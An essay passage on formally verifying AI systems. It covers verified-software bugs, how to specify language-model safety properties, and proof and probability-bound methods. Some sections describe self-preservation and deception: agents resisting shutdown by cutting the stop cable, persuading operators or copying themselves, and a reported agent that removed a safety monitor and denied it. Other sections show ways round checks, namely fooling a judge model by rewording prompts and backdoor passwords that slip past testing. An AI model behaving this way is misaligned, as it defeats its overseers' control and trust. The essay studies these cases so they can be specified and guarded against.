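Another approach is to verify the C code that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found this feasible in concept, but existing tools could not handle the scale required. Szász and colleagues expect any practical method to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, such as a fixed order of operations. A seller's promise would then have to cover the chip, the library and perhaps the batch size, as well as the weights.

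### Two verified programs that had bugs

Ordinary software has a longer history of proofs, and two disputes in 2026 show where verified programs still fail.

zlib is a widely used compression library. An AI system rewrote it in Lean and proved the result correct. The theorem that de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presents is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. On its own, this is a weak specification, since a program that copied its input unchanged would satisfy it, but the project also proved properties of the compression format.

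*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes a test in which another AI agent attacked the program with malformed inputs. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. That code used the file size stated in the archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of exabytes could crash the program.

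The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To reserve memory for n bytes, the runtime computed 24 + n. If n was close to the largest number the machine could store, the sum wrapped around to a small one. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes for a program that was about to read far more. Lean fixed this in version 4.29.1 on 14 April 2026. The proofs assumed that the runtime worked, so this was a failure of the trusted base in the strict sense, whereas the archive bug was outside the specification.

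The second dispute was about Cryspen, which develops formally verified cryptography. On 5 February 2026, the consultancy Symbolic Software (2026) published several vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries and objected to the company's promise of the "highest level of assurance". It also pointed out that Cryspen's library libcrux had silently produced wrong outputs on some platforms in late 2025. According to *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a fault of this kind caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which sells competing expertise, but an advisory listed by GCVE (2026) credits Kobeissi with first reporting at least two of the bugs that Cryspen fixed.

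Cryspen replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan wrote that proofs cover only the verified modules, and that users must also trust the compilers, the system libraries and the verification tools. The known bugs were in unverified parts, such as a wrapper around older code and a fallback routine for certain processors, which Bhargavan had written. "So far," Bhargavan wrote, "no bugs have been found in the verified code." Bhargavan's experience with an earlier library, HACL*, followed a similar pattern. Its verified source generates 135,000 lines of code, to which a compiler adds about 1,800 unverified lines. In nine years of use, most of the bugs that users reported were in those unverified lines, though the team twice found errors in the specifications.

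Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reports three errors in the formal material for ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard meant to resist quantum computers. The simplest is a rounding mistake. To round a division by N to the nearest whole number, one adds N/2 before dividing. The specification for decompression divides by 2ᵈ, so it should add half of that, but it adds 1664, which is right for compression, where N is 3329. For d = 1, decompressing zero therefore gives 832 instead of 0. Another part of the specification omits a necessary transformation. The third error is a lemma stating that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit into one bit.

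In all three places the program itself was correct, so a proof should have failed. None did, because Cryspen's build settings made the proof tool accept the relevant modules without checking them. Some were skipped because checking was slow. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed these modules as verified.

Bhargavan's statement is correct if "code" means the program that users run. But I would not call a module verified when nobody had run its proof, and the unrun proof matters more to a customer than the wrong constant. Both the specification and the checking step failed, and the rest of the trusted base exists to support that checking. Kobeissi later counted thirteen vulnerabilities in the company's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Amazon's verified cryptography has the same types of weakness, but in Kobeissi's comparison the two projects differ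 considerably in how carefully they document their limits and run their proofs.

### Checking without trusting the seller

The idea of shipping a proof with a product comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s for computers that had to run programs from untrusted sources. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety rules. The recipient's computer works out the proof obligation from the program it received, then checks that the proof meets that obligation. If someone alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the rules.

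With a neural network, the seller could search for a proof for weeks, using any verifier and hardware, and the buyer wouldn't have to trust any of it. The buyer would write the specification, or at least read it, derive the query from the delivered weights, and run a checker they chose themselves. Lean already has a site where anyone can submit an independent proof checker. A buyer who reruns every proof, including those in slow modules, also doesn't have to rely on a status page.

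This requires the seller to hand over the weights, which many companies treat as their most valuable secret. If the network runs on the seller's computers, the buyer also needs evidence that it is the network in the certificate. *TAO* (2025) describes a way to check this despite differences in rounding. The protocol sets a tolerance for each operation, and if the two sides disagree about a result, it narrows the dispute to a single operation that takes little computation to recheck. The buyer could then confirm that the seller ran the promised network, but would still need the certificate to know whether that network has the promised property.

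## Can the safety of a language model be specified?

A certificate is worth paying for only if it covers a property the buyer cares about. The engineers behind ACAS Xu could write the properties they cared about as intervals and comparisons. Buyers of a language model care about things like whether it will help someone build a weapon. The model writes text by repeatedly choosing a token, which is a word or part of a word. Many language models now also work as agents, whose output can operate tools such as an email or bank account.

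A desired property of a language model becomes a proof obligation only when someone specifies what the checker observes, which predicate (a formula that is true or false of the observation) must hold, which inputs are covered, and which assumptions are made about the world. The table does this for five such properties.

| Obligation | Observed | Predicate | Inputs | Assumed of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
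| No payment above $1,000 without approval | log of payments and approvals | a formula over the log | all messages and tool results | every payment appears in the log, and only authorised people can approve |
| Secrets do not influence messages to outsiders | pairs of runs | the messages are identical | all pairs that differ only in the secrets | the lists of secrets and outsiders are complete |
| No help with dangerous weapons | replies | "helps" has no definition | all conversations | what the user knows and can obtain |
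| No deception | statements and their effects | "believes" and "intends" have disputed definitions | all conversations | how the listener reacts |
| Acceptance of shutdown | stop requests and later activity | a formula for stopping, but none for "does not resist" | all situations before and after a request | no copies run elsewhere |

Randomness complicates all five. A language model usually picks each token at random, using probabilities it computes, and the standard formula gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the provider cuts off the unlikely tokens, the model alone could produce any text of permitted length, so a claim that it never writes a particular text is false. The proof obligation must then either bound the probability of that text or apply to a larger system that checks the model's output before it takes effect.

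### Payments

The payment rule is the easiest of the five because nobody has to interpret prose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages with named fields. The application, not the model, fills in the field that records who sent the message. Another field can name the tool the model is calling. A payment is a message addressed to the payment tool, and its amount is a number.

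Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Here G means "at every step" and O means "now or at some earlier step". For every payment number n, recipient r and amount a:

G ( pay(n, r, a) ∧ a > 1000 → O approve(n, r, a) )

Whenever the agent pays more than $1,000, an approval with the same number, recipient and amount must already be in the log.

The formula still allows payments that its author would not want. If a manager approves payment 17 for $5,000 and the agent makes it twice, both payments satisfy the formula, because the approval is in the log each time. A second formula can forbid reusing a payment number. Six payments of $900 to the same recipient also pass, so the rule needs a daily or weekly limit on the total. These repairs are easy to write once somebody has thought of them.

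The rule's assumptions need the same attention. "Approve" is only an event in a log, so the rule is useless if the agent can create that event itself or if a manager approves requests without reading them. An agent with an email account could also commit the company to a $50,000 contract without using the payment tool. Still, a company can list these ways around the rule and block most of them, and a small program outside the model can enforce the rule whatever the model writes.

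### Secrets

Suppose an assistant can read a company's salary file and also answers email from outsiders. A simple rule that no outgoing message may contain a figure from the file would miss figures spelled out in words, as well as sentences like "she earns about twice as much as he does". No list could cover every way to reveal a salary.

A hyperproperty avoids the list. In 1982 Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference, which compares two runs that differ only in their secrets:

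for all runs r and r′, G ( pub(r) = pub(r′) ) → G ( out(r) = out(r′) )

Here pub is everything the assistant receives apart from the secrets, including the random numbers it uses to choose tokens, and out is what it sends to outsiders. If pub is the same in both runs, the outgoing messages must match character for character. This condition has the same form as the fairness condition for lending, with the salary file in place of the protected attribute. The formula can be written without defining "reveal" or anything else that depends on what words mean, which is rare for a property of a language model.

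Requiring that an assistant's replies to outsiders not depend on secrets is stricter than most companies want. If the diary is secret and an outsider proposes a meeting on Tuesday, the assistant can't reply that Tuesday is full, because with a different diary it would have replied differently. The usual fix is to choose a summary d of the secrets that outsiders may learn, such as the list of free hours, and to apply the requirement only when d(s) = d(s′), where s and s′ are the secrets in the two runs being compared. Deciding what d contains is straightforward for a diary. But if an assistant negotiates a price within a secret budget, every offer depends on the budget, and it is hard to see what d could be other than the whole negotiating strategy.

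The formula also covers only information that someone has labelled as secret. If the model learned a salary during training, or a colleague mentioned it in an email that nobody labelled, the assistant can repeat it without violating the formula.

### Weapons, and a second model as the judge

OpenAI's first red line is that its models should never facilitate severe harms, including the creation of biological and nuclear weapons. The difficulty is the word "facilitate". One could try to define it by comparing someone's chance of success with and without the model's reply:

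P(success | reply) − P(success | no reply) ≤ τ

Nobody can observe either probability in this formula, and both depend on who is asking. A page of a chemistry textbook adds nothing for a chemist but may add a good deal for someone else. Ten replies can also each stay below τ but together exceed it, even if they went to ten different accounts.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, treats this dependence on context as general. The workshop's participants agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one setting and a catastrophe in another. They gave the example of a robot spilling water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

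Parts of the weapons rule can be specified exactly. For example, a company could require that no reply contain a genetic sequence from a fixed list. That is easy to check, but a reply that described an organism in prose, without giving its listed sequence, would pass.

A common workaround is to let a second model decide. Call it J, and let it read a conversation c and the first model's reply f(c) and return a score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful). The obligation becomes:

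for every conversation c, J(c, f(c)) < 0.5

Every symbol is now defined, since J is a fixed file of numbers and its score is computed by arithmetic. But the obligation now constrains only J's score, not harm. A harmful reply that J scores at 0.3 satisfies the obligation, so even a perfect proof would not rule that reply out.

This matters more the harder someone looks for J's mistakes. Suppose J misses 2% of harmful replies (an invented figure). That may be tolerable for ordinary traffic. But if someone tries a hundred wordings of the same request, and each has an independent 2% chance of producing a harmful reply that J misses, the chance that at least one gets through is 87%. Training the first model against J also pushes it toward J's mistakes, because the training rewards every reply with a low score, including harmful ones that J misreads. A model that refuses every request also satisfies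 the obligation, so the specification must require usefulness too, just as the runway network needed an obligation in each direction.

Nobody can also check this specification by reading it, as a person can with the specification of Hoare's one-line program, because the judge J has billions of parameters. People can only test J on examples that people have labelled, so J is like a camera with a measured error. The supplier may be able to prove the part of the claim that concerns J, but the part that connects J to harm rests on data.

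I think judge models are still useful in contracts, because a buyer and a seller can agree on a particular J before the work starts and avoid arguing afterwards about what "harmful" meant. They would have to name the exact version, since any update to J changes the obligation. *Science of Safe AI* suggests a related use, in which a model that handles both text and images checks an image against requirements written in ordinary language. That would supply a predicate for "there is a pedestrian in the picture", with the same caveat.

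### Deception

Deception has a formal definition, which Ward, Toni and colleagues proposed in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Roughly, a speaker S deceives a listener T about a statement φ if:

- S intentionally causes T to believe φ
- φ is false
- S does not believe φ

They define belief and intention through behaviour, so that nobody has to settle whether a machine has a mind. T believes φ if T acts as T would after observing that φ is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false. S intends an effect if it is part of the reason for S's choice, meaning that S would have been content to do something else had the effect been guaranteed anyway. A true but misleading remark from S to T can count as deception, which seems right.

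The definition misses deception when the listener's belief doesn't affect what the listener does. Suppose an agent tells an auditor that its logs are complete, knowing that they aren't. The auditor believes this but would have approved the product anyway to meet a deadline. Since nothing the auditor does depends on the logs, the auditor has no belief about them under the definition, and the lie doesn't count as deception, although most people would say it plainly is. The definition also covers some acts that aren't objectionable. A program that bluffs at poker satisfies all three conditions, although the other players have no grounds for complaint.

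Applying the definition also requires a causal model of the situation that specifies the choices available to S and T, what each can observe and what each is trying to achieve. Ward and colleagues can supply one for a small game, but for an ordinary conversation with a language model, somebody would have to invent most of it. Whether the definition was met would then depend on their assumptions.

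A narrower property can do without beliefs and intentions. A week before it published the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports. Suppose that agents have to report on their work in a form with fixed fields, one of which lists actions that the agent denies taking. For every action a, one can then require:

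G ( deny(a) → ¬ O do(a) )

Under this rule, an agent may deny an action only if the action is not in the log. The rule would have caught the false denial, provided that something other than the missing monitor had recorded the removal. It does not cover misleading remarks outside the form, where most deception would probably take place.

### Shutdown

A first attempt at the shutdown obligation is about as simple as the payment rule. If F with a time limit means "at some point within that time", then:

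G ( stop → F≤60s halted )

A specification might require that every stop request lead to a halt within 60 seconds. Like the car with the covered camera, an agent could satisfy this by blocking the input: if it cuts the cable to the stop button, no request ever arrives. It could also persuade its operator not to press the button, or start a copy of itself on another computer before halting.

Researchers have therefore tried to define an agent that has no reason to interfere with its shutdown button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined one such proposal, utility indifference, in *Corrigibility* (2015). The agent maximises one utility function until somebody presses the button, then maximises another that rewards shutting down. A correction term makes the two outcomes equally good in expectation, so the agent won't give up any expected utility to prevent or cause a press.

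But the agent has no incentive to keep the button working either. If the copper in the button's cable is worth a few dollars to the agent's main task, the agent gains by pulling it out, because it loses nothing when the button stops working. Soares and colleagues also wanted any new systems the agent builds to keep the shutdown behaviour, and they concluded that no proposal had been shown to meet all their requirements.

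In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues model an agent that accepts shutdown because it is unsure what people want. The agent can take an action with unknown value U, switch itself off for a value of 0, or defer to a person who may switch it off. If the person knows U and allows the action only if U is positive, deferring has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), the most the agent can expect from deciding alone.

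The result depends on the person choosing well. Suppose U is +10 with probability p, which is above one half, and −10 otherwise, and that the person chooses wrongly in a fraction e of cases. Acting at once is then worth 10(2p − 1) on average, while deferring is worth 10(p − e). Deferring is better only if e < 1 − p, meaning the person is wrong less often than the agent expects to be. An agent that is 95% sure its action is good will therefore bypass anyone who errs more than one time in twenty, even when its confidence is misplaced and people need the switch.

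OpenAI's new rule on oversight covers that case. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news account, reports that the model must remain correctable and treat its own judgement as fallible even when it is confident. It must cooperate when people with the proper authority monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and may not hide relevant information, obstruct correction or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. The rule also covers human control over future models.

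This describes what people want better than any of the formulas do. It excludes the cases of the cut cable, the persuaded operator and the overconfident agent. But it relies on the words "obstruct", "indirectly", "relevant" and "legitimate", which nobody has reduced to predicates. For example, an agent that truthfully points out that a shutdown will lose three hours of work is presumably not obstructing its operator, since the rule requires the model to raise its objections through proper channels. But an agent could choose which truthful objections to raise in order to keep itself running.

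### Two rules from the Model Spec

The Model Spec has a part that looks much more like logic. Every instruction has a level of authority, from Root (rules that nobody in a conversation can override) through System, Developer and User to Guideline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 version. In the 2025 text, the rule for which instructions the model should follow comes to this:

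instruction i applies if and only if
- no applicable instruction with higher authority conflicts with i,
- no instruction in a later message with the same authority supersedes i, and
- the model does not suspect that i is a mistake.

The definition is recursive because "applicable" appears in its first condition, but each use refers to a higher level, so the recursion ends.

Writing the rule out exposes a gap. Suppose a developer allows replies only in French or Spanish, and a user asks for French and later asks for English. The request for English doesn't apply because it conflicts with the developer's instruction. But it is still a later user message that contradicts the request for French, so under the rule as written, the request for French doesn't apply either. The rule therefore allows the model to answer in Spanish, which the user never mentioned. A sensible reader would probably choose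 French anyway, but a verifier checks only the formula. Adding the word "applicable" to the second condition as well fixes this, so that the request for French still applies.

A rule's level also determines what kind of obligation it produces. A Root rule must hold in every conversation. A User-level rule must hold unless a user or developer has explicitly lifted it, so its obligation has a precondition. Context can implicitly lift a Guideline, and nobody can write down the precondition for that. OpenAI prefers to place as many instructions as possible at the Guideline level, because it gives users the most freedom.

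Even for Root rules, the order of priority is easier to specify than what counts as a conflict. A lower instruction counts as conflicting with a higher one if it goes against the higher one's "implied intent", and there is no formula for implied intent. The 2026 revision puts more weight on intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models acting in the world have to go beyond the specific instructions they receive. Relying more on intent is likely to make the models more useful, but it makes their rules harder to formalise.

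The new version also contains a Root rule that is tempting to state as a hyperproperty. In the wording that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should "treat the side effects of its actions as real" unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task seems to be a simulation or an evaluation. OpenAI's reason, according to 日本時事新聞, is that tests measure safety correctly only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. That suggests:

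for all tasks t and t′, if t′ is t with a sentence added that calls it a test, the agent takes the same actions in both.

As before, the two runs use the same random numbers, and neither task contains an instruction to ignore side effects.

The formula is precise, and anyone can look for counterexamples by adding the sentence and running the agent twice. It still differs from the rule in both directions. OpenAI's rule also covers tasks that merely show signs of being a test, such as a company with an implausible name or a suspiciously tidy set of files. Removing those signs changes the task itself, so there is no natural pair of runs to compare. And an agent that carelessly deletes other people's files in both runs satisfies the formula perfectly. To rule that out, someone would have to define a side effect, which means separating what the user wanted from everything else the action did.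 (Mowshowitz asks why the rule mentions only side effects, since the direct effects of an action are presumably just as real.)

A more basic obstacle to treating the whole Model Spec as a specification is that the obligation "the model follows the Model Spec" is currently false. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

### How much of a specification is enough

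In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Dodds, who applies formal methods to clients' software at the company, argues that software requirements are normally undefined. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and small operating-system kernels are exceptions because they have a clear boundary and an agreed purpose. Verifying them is expensive but feasible. Dodds sees good reason to believe that no precise and coherent specification can be written for most other systems, including web browsers and word processors.

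The main evidence is an attempt to formalise PDF, the document format. PDF has a published standard and many working implementations, and Galois spent several years on the work for a US defence research project. But PDF readers try to open damaged files, and each repairs them in its own way, so nobody could determine whether most of the files in a large collection were good or bad. The finished specification matched neither what the readers do nor any agreed view of what they should do. "Helps with a weapon" is unlikely to be easier to specify than PDF.

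Dodds's argument is about software and doesn't mention human values. Some people who work on formal methods for AI security make the stronger claim that any formula for human values would have gaps, and that a powerful enough optimiser would find them. On this view, the proof itself is dangerous because people would rely on a system that satisfies the formula but violates the values it was meant to capture.

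This seems right about values, but the argument applies to small properties too. Splitting a payment into six parts can also satisfy a formula while defeating its purpose. Such gaps are more likely to be closable for payments than for weapons. The company wants to limit the money leaving its account, and a log records that amount, so the predicate can match the intended limit very closely. With weapons, the harm would happen months later in a place that no checker observes, and the predicate can be applied only to the text of a conversation.

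Others answer that even partial properties are useful, and Dodds largely agrees. The compiler for the programming language Rust guarantees that ordinary Rust programs make no memory errors, and programmers value this even though it doesn't guarantee that the programs do anything sensible. Dodds also counts a single test case as a small specification, popular because it is useful immediately and takes little effort. OpenAI seems to have made a similar choice about values. *Our approach to the model spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. The models are supposed to follow a chain of command, which at least has an ordering that one can write down.

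*Science of Safe AI* is more hopeful about the hard cases. Its participants found no concise definition of safety, and they accepted that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no analytical form. They treat this as a research problem and ask for specification languages that combine absolute and statistical requirements, and that might even express whether people perceive a system as safe. They leave open whether an agent's tool calls can be guaranteed safe. The payment rule suggests that they can be when their effects are recorded as numbers in a log. I am less optimistic about a language for perceived safety, because better notation doesn't help when people disagree about what to specify.

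Dodds expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, which would leave specification as the main obstacle: "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." For Dodds, a good specification should, among other things, stay much the same while the system changes. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 is the eighth version since May 2024, according to 日本時事新聞. A proof about one version would need at least a review after each revision, whereas a company's limit on unapproved payments would not need to change when OpenAI revises the Model Spec.

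## Proofs and probability bounds for language models

Even when everyone accepts the formula for a language model's obligation, the verifiers that settle ACAS Xu queries can't prove it. On the competition's vision transformers, which are small, the winning tool still left more than a third of the queries undecided. Researchers have responded by looking for shorter proofs, which rely on knowing how a particular network works, or by settling for a bound on, or an estimate of, how often the network fails.

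### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, started with a transformer small enough to take apart. It reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and returns the largest. It has a single attention layer, the component with which a transformer decides how much weight to give each item in its input. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and on average these gave the right answer for 99.92% of lists. The obligation is:

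the share of lists on which the network is right is at least b.

Running the network on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million, proves the exact figure. This brute-force proof takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations, and adding one number to each list would multiply that by 80.

Shortening the proof requires an explanation of why the network is right, which Gross and colleagues found in the weights. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so 50 gets over 200,000 times as much weight as 40. The network then copies the number with the most weight. A list like 49, 49, 49, 50 is harder because the three 49s together get 47% of the weight.

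Because attention takes weighted averages, a proof can check fewer lists. For the list 12, 30, 50, 7, if the network is right on every list that contains only the maximum (50), the final number (7) and at most one other number from the original, then it is right on the original too. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of the fourth power. Together with reusing some intermediate results, this cuts the computation the proof needs by a factor of about four million. But the proof must count the original list as an error whenever the network fails on one of the simpler lists, which lowers the accuracy bound.

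Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst about whatever the approximations leave out. These are four of the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

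The cruder version bounds two parts of the network separately, so it allows the same input number to have different values in each part. This is also why interval bounds gave y ≤ 2 for the two-unit network.

Gross and colleagues also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the values that someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour. The count was about a billion for the brute-force proof and 16,000 for the cubic proof. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

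Gross and colleagues identified noise as the main obstacle. Each weight matrix in the attention layer is close to a very simple matrix, and the small differences mostly cancel when the matrices act together. Nobody has a short argument for why they cancel, so a proof has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became vacuous (too weak to be informative).

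### A negative result?

Some people who work on formal methods for AI security regard this as roughly a negative result. The method required barely sub-cubic computation for a toy task on a toy network, and they expect anything similar to require far too much computation for commercial transformers. They would rather apply proofs to the ordinary software around the model.

They are probably right about the outcome, but mainly because the cubic proof covers only a single attention layer, not because of the exponents. The number of operations it needs grows as v³k², where v is the number of possible tokens and k is the length of the input. For 100,000 tokens and an input of 1,000, that is about 10²¹ operations, and training a large model takes thousands of times more. But large language models have dozens of layers, with other components in between, and nobody has a comparable proof for them.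 The bounds are also too loose for safety. A proved accuracy of 95.3% allows nearly sixty times as many errors as the networks actually make, and it is an average over all lists, so it does not guarantee a correct answer for any particular list.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes a more favourable view and treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of how a network works. An accurate and simple explanation yields a tight bound and a short proof, so a bound of 70% measures how much the researchers have understood. This is useful, though more to researchers than to customers.

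Later work has tried to remove the manual labour, since Gross and colleagues had to devise their proofs by hand for one task and one kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe. A crosscoder is a second network that re-expresses the activity in many layers of a model as one list of features, and the recipe turns any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes. If ε is the error bound after one layer, the bound after the next is

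K·ε + (new error),

where K is the most by which that layer can magnify a difference. Suppose K is 3 in every layer (an invented figure). An error of 0.01 could then grow to 35 million after twenty layers, even if nothing new were added. For the small story-writing models in the experiments, the recipe gives meaningful bounds for a single layer but vacuous ones for the whole model. Part of the new error comes from features that act on the same unit at once. A training penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 80%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by only 20%. That helps with one term, but the multiplication by K remains.

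In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply a verifier to parts of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Researchers often interpret such a model by training a simpler stand-in for one of its layers and reading off the stand-in's features, such as "cultivating a pathogen". Ladner and Althoff bound how far the stand-in and the original can differ when someone rewords a sentence. Training one stand-in with the verifier's bounds cut the proven maximum difference by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its twenty strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest.

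They treat each layer separately because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so the results do not combine into a statement about what GPT-2 writes. Even a verifier that did scale could not prove that GPT-2's next-token prediction stays the same when a single word is replaced with a synonym, because such replacements change the prediction in 21% of cases.

### Bounds on the probability of failure

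For a single prompt, it is sometimes possible to compute a sound bound on the probability of failure, because a language model assigns a probability to every reply it might give. Suppose a program finds two replies that satisfy a constraint, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.30, and one that violates it, with probability 0.10. The probability of an acceptable reply is then between 0.85 and 0.90, whatever the remaining replies contain. *BEAVER* (2025) tightens such bounds by exploring the most probable unfinished replies first, and proves that they are sound at every step. The method suits short replies with a few likely wordings. If each of 100 tokens had two equally likely options, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ replies, and no program could examine enough of them to give a tight bound unless the first few tokens settled whether a reply satisfied the constraint.

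A customer usually wants a bound for all the prompts that users will send, and the standard way to get one is testing. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. To get it down to one in a million takes about three million trials, or 4.7 million if one of them fails. (The conformal method that Geng and colleagues used for a camera-guided car needed only 999,999 recorded journeys for the same rate. Its guarantee is weaker, because it averages over all the data sets one might have collected, whereas the 3/n bound is correct for at least 95% of them.)

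A service with 100 million conversations a day could have a hundred failures a day and still meet a bound of one in a million. The bound also covers only the failures that the judge detects. If the judge misses half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles. The trials test one version of the model, so an update requires new trials.

The arithmetic assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Suppose one test conversation in 10,000 is about chemistry, and the model fails in 1% of those conversations and in no others. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. If a chemical company buys the model and uses it only for chemistry, the failure rate will be 1%, which is 10,000 times higher, although the original bound was correct.

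An adversary makes this worse by choosing prompts that make the model fail. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a certain twenty-letter password. Three million ordinary conversations would almost certainly not include it, so the tests would support the one-in-a-million bound, but anyone who knows the password could make the model fail every time. No number of further trials with ordinary prompts would help, because the attacker's prompts come from a different source.

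### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded Gross and colleagues' work, wants to estimate the probability of rare failures from a network's weights instead of waiting for them to appear in tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. A detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and they are independent, so all three hold for one input in 10¹⁸. Estimating that rate by sampling alone would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs.

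The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. In a heuristic argument, researchers can make such an assumption without proof and revise it when someone points out a reason why it fails. Heuristic arguments therefore take much less work than proofs, which have to allow for every dependence that nobody has ruled out. This worst-case assumption ruined the bounds for deeper networks.

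The two-unit network from the section on verifiers shows how this works. Its output y is the distance between x₁ and x₂. If both inputs are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, their difference has mean 0 and variance 1/6. If we treat that difference as normally distributed, a standard formula gives each unit an average output of about 0.163, so y should average 0.326. The true average is 1/3, so the estimate is off by about 2%, and we obtained it without running the network. But the same approximation implies that y exceeds 1 about 1.4% of the time, which the case split proved never happens. A heuristic estimate can be accurate for one question and wrong for another, and it may err in either direction.

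*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses a more accurate version that also tracks how far the values in each layer depart from a normal distribution. In tests on networks with 256 units per layer, this version was roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling when there were four hidden layers. It did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would nearly always include no event, and the 3/n rule would then give an upper bound no tighter than one in 1,900.

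These networks had random weights and random inputs, and the accuracy is an average over many of them. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for untrained networks. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling. ARC's earlier methods for estimating rare events had also beaten naive sampling, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*, but the team then moved to these simpler networks to strengthen the theory.

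ARC's long-term plan is to train a model against the estimate until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. Another algorithm would search for kinds of input that raise the estimate, which would address the problem of the adversary. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that the "mechanistic" estimates the plan relies on have no clear definition, and that there is no non-trivial example in which the researchers fully understand how to describe a network's structure to an estimator. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its text reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC intends to record structure as training creates it. A buyer would then need access to the training run as well as the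 weights. In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet", which seems fair.

### Rice's theorem

Some writers argue that no amount of computing or ingenuity will produce a general check for safety. They usually start from Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953 and has three premises:

- The property concerns what a program computes, not how someone wrote it or how long it takes.
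- Some programs have the property and others don't.
- The checker must answer yes or no, correctly and in finite time, for every program.

The conclusion is that no such checker exists.

To see why, suppose a checker could decide whether any given program ever outputs a certain forbidden text. For any program M and input w, we could write a new program that runs M on w, discards the result and then outputs the forbidden text. The new program outputs that text exactly when M stops on w. The checker could therefore decide whether any program stops on any input, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the general form of this proof to argue that nobody can verify the alignment of AGI systems. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) proves the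 theorem by another route, in Rocq. The theorem's premises fit the commercial question badly.

A buyer wants a proof about one product, not a checker for every possible program. Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof about y := x + 1, or about any other program built to be provable. It also allows a sound checker that sometimes returns "don't know", as most verifiers for ordinary programs already do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary models, but point out that developers can assemble infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations. They conclude that developers should build alignment into the architecture, along with a guarantee that the system always stops. This answers the impossibility argument but doesn't help with today's language models,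 which developers choose for their performance after training, not for a structure that anyone can reason about. The approach also requires a definition of "aligned".

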